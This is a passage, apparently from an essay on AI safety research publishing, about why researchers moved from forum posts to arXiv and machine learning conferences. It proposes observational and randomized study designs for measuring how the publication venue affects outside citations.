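Most of these causes arrived within about 18 months of each other, so annual totals can't show how much each contributed. They also affected where safety researchers published. As academics became interested, safety researchers had more reason to write for them, and by the winter of 2023–24 MATS was welcoming signs that its fellows were choosing publishable projects. Engagement may therefore have caused some of the move to arXiv and machine learning conferences.

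Publishing on arXiv and at conferences most plausibly played a supporting role. When language models made safety questions easy to study, newcomers could find definitions, methods and benchmarks in papers they knew how to search for and cite. If all of that had been in forum threads, many would probably have started more slowly or used other terms. This is a reasonable guess, but no one has tested it.

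### How to test the effect of venue

The simplest study would compare Alignment Forum posts that later appeared on arXiv with similar posts that did not. A researcher would match the posts on date, subject, length, karma and the author's earlier publications, then count citations over the next two years from authors with no link to the safety community. The count would exclude citations from within that community because they could increase without the work reaching anyone new.

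Matching would leave a serious problem, because authors choose the posts they think are best to convert into papers and improve them while doing so. Research on free access to journal articles has the same problem. Free articles often get 50% to 200% more citations than paywalled ones, but authors may be more likely to make their better work free.

An experiment could avoid this. Volunteers would offer posts that they were willing to have rewritten, and the organisers would assign each post at random to one of three groups:

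- *Post only:* the original stays on the forum.
- *Rewritten, forum only:* an editor turns it into a conventional paper, and the author posts that version on the forum.
- *Rewritten, on arXiv:* the author puts the same kind of paper on arXiv as well.

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of rewriting, and comparing the last two would show the effect of arXiv. Suppose 20% of the rewritten posts got an outside citation without arXiv and 40% with it. The organisers would need about 80 posts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 100 hours per post, about what the Goodhart paper took, rewriting 160 posts would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Language models could now do much of the formatting, though. Authors in the second group would also have to keep their papers off arXiv for two years, and many would refuse.

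An easier study could use decisions that conferences have already made. A researcher could take safety papers with similar scores near ICLR's borderline, where luck decides many cases, and compare later outside citations of the accepted and rejected papers. Many authors post their papers on arXiv in either case, so this would measure what acceptance adds to a preprint. Some rejected papers would get into another conference within a year, which would make the effect of acceptance look smaller than it is.

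Neither design would fully answer the historical question. Both measure what happens to one text when the rest of the field stays the same, but the change after 2018 affected the whole field. Once hundreds of safety papers are on arXiv, an academic who finds one may follow its references to a forum post, so the posts in a comparison group benefit too. A researcher could study that wider effect by comparing subjects that moved to conferences early with subjects that stayed on the forum. Interpretability and agent foundations are the obvious pair, but interpretability is much easier to test by experiment, so it would probably have grown faster wherever its researchers had published.
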